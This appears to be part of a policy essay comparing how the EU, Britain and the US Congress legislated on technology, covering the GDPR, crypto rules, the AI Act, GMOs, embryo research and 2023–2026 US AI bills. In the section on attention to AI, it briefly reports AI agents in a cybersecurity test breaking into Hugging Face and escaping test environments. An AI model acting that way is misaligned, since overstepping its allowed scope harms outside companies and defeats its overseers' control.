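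The voting rule does not explain the deadlock over asylum. In September 2015 ministers outvoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece. Hungary and Poland took in nobody under the scheme. Leaders afterwards sought a consensus that the treaties did not require, and the 2016 reform failed. The GDPR and the crypto regulation both passed while asylum reform was stalled, although the replacement reform passed a week before ministers gave the AI Act final approval, which might suggest that progress on asylum and on technology is linked.

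A qualified majority is also no easier to reach than the support a bill needs in Washington. If the line holds 100 equal blocks of the EU's population instead of 100 senators, moving a policy left needs block 65's support and moving it right needs block 36's, so any policy from 36 to 65 is stuck. The range for the Senate with a president at 20 was slightly narrower, at 34 to 60. Under unanimity, the range would be the whole line. This comparison leaves out the European Parliament and the required number of member states, but it suggests that something besides the threshold helped the EU pass its technology laws.

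### Why the privacy, crypto and AI laws passed

One advantage was that hardly anyone wanted to keep the status quo. Before the GDPR, each member state had its own privacy law based on a 1995 directive, so a company selling across Europe faced 28 versions. A single market is the main purpose of the EU, and governments expect common rules to replace national ones.

Preemption still caused disputes. Austria voted against the GDPR in April 2016 because it thought the regulation weakened existing protection in some respects, much as California later objected to the ADPPA. But Austria had less than 2% of the EU's population and could not keep the text off the agenda, whereas the Speaker of the House in 2022, who could keep a bill from a floor vote, was a Californian. Other member states with strong laws accepted clauses that let them keep extra rules in some areas, such as employees' data. The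 GDPR also lets individuals sue for compensation. Companies had less to fear from this than in the United States, because few European countries had class actions on the American scale.

The GDPR drew wide attention before it passed. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments in committee, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance put privacy on front pages in 2013. The attention probably helped the law pass, since the companies with the most to lose were American and no large European party wanted to defend them.

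Facebook's announcement of its own digital currency in June 2019 alarmed finance ministers and gave the crypto regulation a similar push. The European Parliament passed the regulation by 517 votes to 38. It bars both issuers and exchanges from paying interest on stablecoins, an issue that American banks and crypto companies fought over in the CLARITY Act. European negotiators also didn't have to argue about a leader with crypto holdings like Trump's.

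The AI Act became prominent during negotiations because ChatGPT came out 19 months after the Commission proposed the act. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023, then gave way. Parliament approved the act by 523 votes to 46. The speeches from 33 parliaments showed that European parties divide over AI and jobs, but the act mostly regulates products and does not change taxes or welfare.

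### Applying the AI Act

Passing the AI Act was easier than putting it into effect. The act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to turn these requirements into technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the act.

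The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

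In November 2025 the Commission proposed a bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone those rules. The official reason was to have the standards and other support ready first (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). Parliament approved the changes on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval on June 29 (notice from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

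| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged, with fines from August 2026 |
| Ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people or child abuse images | Not in the original act | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
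| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The AI Act still counts as a regulatory success, because its bans and its duties on general-purpose models already bind companies. But anyone counting laws passed would have recorded it as complete in 2024, when most of its requirements for high-risk systems were more than three years from taking effect. Legislators got the act passed by leaving the hard technical questions to standards bodies, and the lack of expertise that people expect to stop legislators then delayed the standards.

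Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are cosmetic and only buy time. Digital rights groups attacked the proposal for the opposite reason, calling it a retreat from protections the EU had already promised. The EU took 37 months to pass the AI Act but only seven to postpone part of it, because the August 2026 deadline forced a decision. Legislators have less reason to fear being locked into a rule if they can revise it this quickly.

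The other two laws have had clearer effects. After the crypto regulation took effect, large exchanges stopped offering Tether's main stablecoin to European customers because Tether had not sought a license. Under the GDPR, Ireland's regulator supervises many of the biggest American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Critics long accused it of being slow and lenient. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, but only after regulators from other countries overruled its decision not to impose a fine.

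### The deadlock over modified crops

Genetically modified crops are the main counterexample to the EU's record. In 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, and the first large shipments of modified American soybeans reached Europe later that year. Shoppers who had just learned to distrust official assurances about food were now hearing similar assurances about modified crops. From 1998 several governments refused to approve more of these crops until the EU had stricter rules, and approvals stopped until 2004.

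The EU did write those rules during the halt, in a 2001 directive and a 2003 regulation. A company must get approval for each modified crop before anyone may grow or import it. The EU's food safety agency assesses the crop, and the Commission drafts a decision. A committee of officials from every member state votes on the draft by qualified majority, and an appeal committee votes if the first reaches no result. If neither produces a qualified majority for or against, the Commission has to decide alone.

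EU member states almost always deadlock when they vote on authorizing genetically modified organisms. The European Commission's *Reviewing the decision-making process on genetically modified organisms (GMOs)* (2015) reports that the states had never reached a qualified majority either way since the 2003 regulation took effect. Smart, Blum and Wesseler (2015), in *EU Member States’ Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops*, found one exception in 118 ballots between 2003 and 2015. EU committees seldom deadlock on other subjects. Of the 1,946 votes that standing committees took in 2012, 82, or about 4%, ended without a result.

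In February 2014, 19 states opposed a type of insect-resistant maize, five supported it and four abstained, but the 19 still fell short of the qualified majority needed to settle the question. Abstaining suits a government that wants to avoid angering either its voters or its trading partners, because the Commission then takes the blame for the outcome.

Complexity does not seem to have caused this deadlock. Smart and colleagues found that votes depended on the state, with no apparent influence from the type of crop or its intended use. In the Council and the appeal committee, Austria and Croatia always voted against approval and the Netherlands always voted in favor. Most states' positions hardly changed, as with guns in the US Senate, even though the scientific assessment differed from case to case. The divide was mainly between countries rather than parties, so positions on an issue can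 become fixed without the issue becoming partisan.

However, the EU had already regulated modified crops strictly, and its deadlock was over how to apply those rules. In the United States, a new technology usually stays legal if legislators cannot agree. In the EU, a modified crop is illegal until someone approves it, so deadlock favors the opponents, although the Commission weakens this effect by approving crops itself. By 2015 the EU allowed farmers to grow one modified crop and companies to import 61, while American regulators had cleared 115 for cultivation.

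In 2015 the EU let each member state ban growing approved genetically modified crops on grounds other than safety, and 19 of the 28 states soon did so for all or part of their territory. The Commission proposed the same option for imported food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected it by 577 votes to 75. Many livestock farmers depend on imported soybeans, most of them modified, and national bans would have split the single market. The dispute continued in 2026, when Parliament voted 460 to 189 to object to the renewed approval of a modified maize, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)*. Such objections do not bind the Commission.

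### New genomic techniques

Gene editing reopened the question because newer methods such as CRISPR can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding a gene from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that these plants fall under the rules on genetically modified organisms. In July 2023 the European Commission proposed loosening the rules for them.

The proposal stalled in the Council, largely over patents. Small seed companies and farmers' groups feared that a few large firms would own the new varieties, and in 2024 the European Parliament voted to ban patents on them. Some governments also wanted labels. In March 2025 the Council agreed on a negotiating position that would let member states ban cultivation of the more heavily edited plants, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *European Union takes giant leap forward toward embracing technologically enhanced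 agriculture* (2025). Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal that December.

The Council adopted the deal on April 21, 2026. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record six states against and three abstaining. Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026), from a French group that campaigns against the technology, reports that the 18 states in favor had 66.59% of the EU's population. The proposal needed 65%, so it would have failed if any supporter with more than about seven million people had abstained. Inf'OGM also notes that France, with about 15% of that population, had changed its long-standing position. Ministers adopted the text without discussion at a meeting on foreign affairs because ambassadors had already settled it.

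Parliament approved it without amendments on June 17. Under the regulation, edited plants that breeders could in principle have produced by conventional methods will need no risk assessment, and only their seeds will need labels. All other edited plants stay under the rules for modified organisms, though with a lighter assessment in some cases. According to European Commission guidance, the regulation applies from July 17, 2028.

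Objections in the Council were mostly about consumer choice and precaution. Austria argued that shoppers had a right to know what they were buying and that the criteria for the first category lacked a scientific basis. Slovakia objected mainly to the lack of labels. In Parliament, the right-wing Patriots group said the vote did not concern genetically modified organisms, which it still opposed. Putting gene-edited plants in a separate legal category probably helped some members vote for them without reversing their position on older genetically modified crops.

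The proposal was contentious but not unusually slow, taking 35 months, two fewer than the AI Act. It is not a regulatory success as defined here, because it removes constraints. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls it the most radical change to the EU's rules on modified organisms in three decades. After about 20 years of deadlock over approvals, the EU changed the law for a new group of plants and kept the old rules for the rest.

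### Britain's embryo law

The British Parliament legislated on embryos while the subject was prominent and morally divisive. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body, was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to study the consequences. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing body and a ban on keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, about when the first trace of a spine appears. Warnock wanted a limit that anyone could count and a court could enforce.

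In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research altogether. It was a private member's bill, one that a member introduces without the government's support, and it failed because its opponents used up the little time available for such bills. Scientists, doctors and patients spent the next five years making the case for the research, while medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing system. Days before the decisive vote in 1990, researchers announced the first pregnancies after tests on embryos for inherited disease, which gave members a concrete benefit to weigh.

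The government brought in its own bill in late 1989, with one version of the clause on embryo research banning it and another allowing it on embryos up to 14 days old. Members chose between them in a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. The Commons voted to allow research by 364 to 193 in April 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November. The act made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a license from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority.

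Free votes meant that neither party could claim a victory or blame the other for a defeat. Members also used the bill to lower the general time limit for abortions to 24 weeks. Abortion blocked the American bills on cloning, but it did not block this one because the British parties had not taken sides on it. The government guaranteed the parliamentary time that Powell had lacked. The two-version clause made members choose between banning research and limiting it, so opponents of research could not keep the subject unregulated by refusing to compromise.

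The regulator's membership could have been another obstacle. By law, fewer than half of its members can come from medicine or embryo research, and none of those members can chair it. American biologists had opposed a similar lay majority in Senator Kennedy's 1977 bill on recombinant DNA. British researchers had more reason to accept one, because after the 1985 vote they knew the alternative might be a ban.

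A British government with a majority in the Commons can pass most of what it wants, so the 1990 act is weaker evidence about a legislature with as many veto points as Congress. But a majority did not guarantee that the act would pass. In 1986 the same governing party, with a majority of about 140 seats, lost a vote on letting shops open on Sundays by 296 to 282. Parliament did not settle that question, which requires no expert knowledge, until 1994, four years after it regulated embryo research.

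Parliament has also updated the act more easily than critics of technology law would expect. In November 2001 a court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the act's definition of an embryo, and within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place one in a woman's womb. Congress has never passed such a ban. In 2015 the Commons voted 382 to 128, again in a free vote, to let the regulator license the technique intended to prevent inherited mitochondrial disease. The American spending rider blocks the same technique.

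## Artificial intelligence in Congress, 2023 to 2026

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Congress has passed one major law that limits what people may do with AI, on fake sexual images, but no general law like the EU's AI Act. Members are still working on several general bills, so the outcome is still open. If a significant reform takes six to ten years, as campaigners usually assume, it is too early to call this a failure before about 2028.

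### A narrow law on sexual images

The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

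The act is a regulatory success, though it puts no duty on the companies that build AI models. Its Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, later led the Senate's talks on a general AI bill, but those talks stalled without an agreement. The narrower act dealt with a harm that had obvious victims, left state laws alone and created no new right to sue. Large platforms, including Meta and Snap, endorsed it.

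Frances Lee's research suggests that Democrats should have become less willing to support the bill once Trump promoted it in a speech to Congress, but both votes against it came from Republicans. The main delay was unrelated to the bill's subject. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but it was dropped from the year-end spending package along with the pandemic preparedness renewal.

Related bills have gone less far. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the act as passed only by the Senate, and it listed a bill against deceptive AI images of federal candidates as only introduced. Unlike the DEFIANCE Act, that bill would change how members and their opponents campaign, which gives each party a reason to worry about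 who gains.

### The hearings and forums of 2023

Congress began by studying AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. That September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework for licensing by an independent body. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine closed forums in the autumn where executives, researchers and advocates briefed senators. They led to a "roadmap" in May 2024 that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research and left regulation to the committees.

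Senators knew more after the forums but still had no bill, so ignorance was not the only obstacle. The learning may have helped later. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, co-chaired a House task force on AI that issued 89 recommendations in December 2024. He went on to write the leading general bill of 2026.

Meanwhile, President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers to report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that later state and federal bills adopted. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

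### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025, Republican leaders tried to block state AI laws. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into the budget bill, which it passed by a single vote in May. To satisfy the rules of budget reconciliation, Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis opposed.

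The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption. After the compromise collapsed, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep the ban, and Cruz also voted to remove it. But opposition to preemption was real and included many Republican governors.

By November 2025, Republicans were trying again to block states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add the measure to the annual defense bill, but negotiators left it out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes a campaign by Leading the Future, a political group backed by large Silicon Valley investors, to replace state laws with a federal framework. It also reports that some Republicans wanted a compromise that would let states keep protecting children and preventing fraud.

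Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he also told advisers to draft legislation for Congress. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. It asked Congress to override state laws on AI development, leave states their general powers over matters such as fraud and child protection, and rely on existing agencies instead of creating an AI regulator.

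### State laws as a substitute

California passed the first state law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models in September 2025. New York followed that December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois enacted a third law in 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. California defines catastrophic risks as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

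The three state laws differ in their details. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois also requires independent audits.

These laws substitute for a federal statute better than most state laws do, because only a few companies build frontier models and a safety plan published for California is public everywhere. But they may reduce the pressure on Congress to act. Vermont's food label law threatened national companies with fines and separate packaging, whereas an AI developer can meet three similar laws with much the same paperwork. The industry mostly wants Congress to protect it from stricter state laws that do not yet exist, and that protection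 is harder to trade for a strict federal rule.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned much of the state model into federal law. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a center in the Commerce Department within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continued.

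The draft's main addition was a requirement for independent audits. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor to check its compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The auditors would decide which safety tests were good enough as the technology changed, so Congress would not have to.

In return, states could not, for three years, enforce laws that specifically regulate AI model development. They could still regulate how companies offer and use AI products. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the line is hard to draw, because a state rule on chatbots, for example, might require changes to how a developer trains the model. The clause would probably have affected the California, New York and Illinois laws most.

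Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, on July 23, the sponsors introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill narrowed the preemption clause, created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports, and gave the government emergency powers. Obernolte said it concentrated on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set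 national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

Many critics of the draft changed their minds. Rep. Lori Trahan's office selected the endorsements in *What They're Saying*, but several include reservations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" and predicted that passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift". AVERI, a research group on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. As of September, LegiScan showed no action on the bill since the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced.

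### The Senate draft and the SAFE AI Act

The Senate talks included Klobuchar, Commerce Committee chair Cruz, and Majority Leader John Thune. By September they were considering a bill stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

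The talks lost momentum within three weeks. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described concerns from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the committee could now take up a bill only after the election.

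Cantwell published a separate framework on catastrophic risks in the autumn. The same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists provisions for safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Unlike the other proposals, the act would let states adopt stronger protections, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". The sponsors were still writing the bill.

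| Proposal | Main duties | Effect on state laws | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | No new regulator | Overrides laws on AI development | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June | Safety plans, incident reports, audits every six months | Overrides laws specifically on model development for three years | Replaced in part by the FRONTIER Act |
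| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar, with emergency powers | Narrower override | In House committees |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care, power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | Talks stalled, no published text |
| SAFE AI Act, November | Safety plans, incident reports, penalties, emergency powers | Allows stronger state laws | Outline only |

### Disputes between and within the parties

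Neither party as a whole rejects federal duties for frontier developers. Republicans helped write every proposal in the table, and the Senate draft, which a Republican majority leader helped negotiate, included a power to block releases. The disagreement about state laws is harder to resolve and does not follow party lines neatly. The White House and House Republican leaders want a broad override of those laws, but Maloy said her bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to write their own safeguards. Among Democrats, Trahan accepted a narrow override that many colleagues opposed, while Jacobs and Beyer refused one.

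The dispute resembles the one over privacy, in which members from states with strong laws had more to lose from a federal rule. But California's delegation is divided on AI. Obernolte and Scott Peters, a Democrat, sponsor the FRONTIER Act, while Jacobs, who like Peters represents a district in the San Diego area, leads the rival bill. A three-year override of state law that covers only model development is also easier to accept than a permanent one covering a whole field.

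The parties disagree more clearly about lawsuits and testing. Democrats have proposed new rights to sue developers, while the White House has asked Congress not to hold developers responsible for what other people do with their models. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. These are old disagreements about courts and the size of government, like those in the surveys of local officials.

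Developers also disagree among themselves. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Before the leak, Anthropic could shape the text without public criticism, the advantage that Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts for business. That advantage shrank once advocates could read the draft.

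### Whether attention has made a law likelier

AI became much more prominent in 2026, partly because of accidents. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jacobs cited companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" as a reason for the SAFE AI Act. Other supporters of regulation mentioned the Hugging Face attack when endorsing the FRONTIER Act.

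Attention seems to have helped. NPR reported in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI development. Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)). The Senate majority leader took part in negotiations himself, which had not happened with a general privacy bill. The proposals became stricter after the June draft, and more than one Republican sponsor stayed with them.

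The results so far support the opposite view. The Take It Down Act passed in 2025, before most of this attention, and no general bill has passed a committee since. Interest also produced competing proposals, and supporters of one can treat it as a reason to oppose another. Cantwell's objections slowed a bill that Klobuchar was negotiating, although both are Democrats who want regulation.

Attention to an issue also did not guarantee it committee time. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the AI bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In this instance the Kids Online Safety Act crowded out the AI bill, without any fight over guns or immigration. The White House had also tried to trade support for the children's bill for a block on state AI laws.

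Both answers can be right because attention affects separate steps. Suppose a general AI bill must win its leaders' interest, then agreement on a text, and then floor time. If, to use invented numbers, the chances are 20%, 50% and 50% in a quiet year, the bill passes 5% of the time. If attention raises the first chance to 80% but lowers the second to 20%, the bill passes 8% of the time. Attention would make the bill less likely to pass only if it pushed the chance of agreement below 12.5%. A visible breakdown in negotiations therefore does not prove that attention has made a law less likely.

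On balance, attention to AI has probably made Congress more likely to pass a law on it within a few years, mainly because the leaders of both chambers now have to deal with the subject. It did not make a law much more likely in autumn 2026, when the election was near. Agreeing on a text would become much harder if party leaders made AI a partisan issue, which it is not yet among voters.

### Chip exports and the defense bill

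The AI measures closest to passage in early December 2026 are several bills to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed them on December 3 (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, quoting Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put them in the annual defense bill.

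The main measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. The government currently allows sales of the older H200 chips to China case by case. Neither chamber had voted on the final defense bill, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

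If it passes, the act will be a partial regulatory success, since it limits who can buy a technology but not what American developers do with it. Like the BIOSECURE Act and the TikTok law, it restricts technology because of a foreign rival and avoids the disputes over preemption and lawsuits. But it goes further than those laws, because the company that would lose the most sales is American and among the most valuable in the world. In 2025 the Senate put a weaker limit in its defense bill, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but negotiators removed it.

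The dispute over chip sales is less between the parties than between the president and members of Congress from both parties. Democrats have criticized Trump openly, and Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference on September 23 about his meeting with Chinese leader Xi Jinping (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). But the main bill's sponsor is Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. A veto would mean rejecting the whole defense bill. Trump vetoed an earlier defense bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode the veto within ten days.

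### A Democratic Congress under a Republican president

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) report in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They expect the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but think a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe could follow. They also note that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result does not clearly show how voters want it regulated.

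Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. The largest change is in who sets the agenda. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone is in line to lead the House committee that received the FRONTIER Act. Cantwell could start from her own framework instead of the September draft, or hold a bill back, as she did with the ADPPA.

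If Democrats hold 51 Senate seats, they will still need nine Republicans to end debate on a bill and 16 to override a veto. A strict rule that Trump opposed needed the same total number of votes under the Republican majority, so the election changes who drafts a bill more than which senators must support the final version.

Democrats who dislike preemption can now keep it out of a bill, and state laws will stay in force if nothing passes. They will therefore accept preemption only in return for stricter duties than the states already impose. Trump wants preemption and can offer his signature, but his administration favors voluntary testing. In June 2026 he ordered a program in which developers share some models with the government before release, and this gives him less reason to accept a binding version.

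Democratic committee chairs will be able to call executives to testify and demand documents about accidents without Trump's approval. Democrats can also try to add a rider to a spending bill that bars the Justice Department from using its money to challenge state AI laws, although Trump would have to sign that bill.

The closest precedent is the law against genetic discrimination, which passed under George W. Bush once Democrats controlled the House agenda. But the Senate had long agreed on that bill, while no general AI bill has come to a vote in either chamber. The new leaders would first have to agree on a text, which Cruz and Klobuchar could not do.
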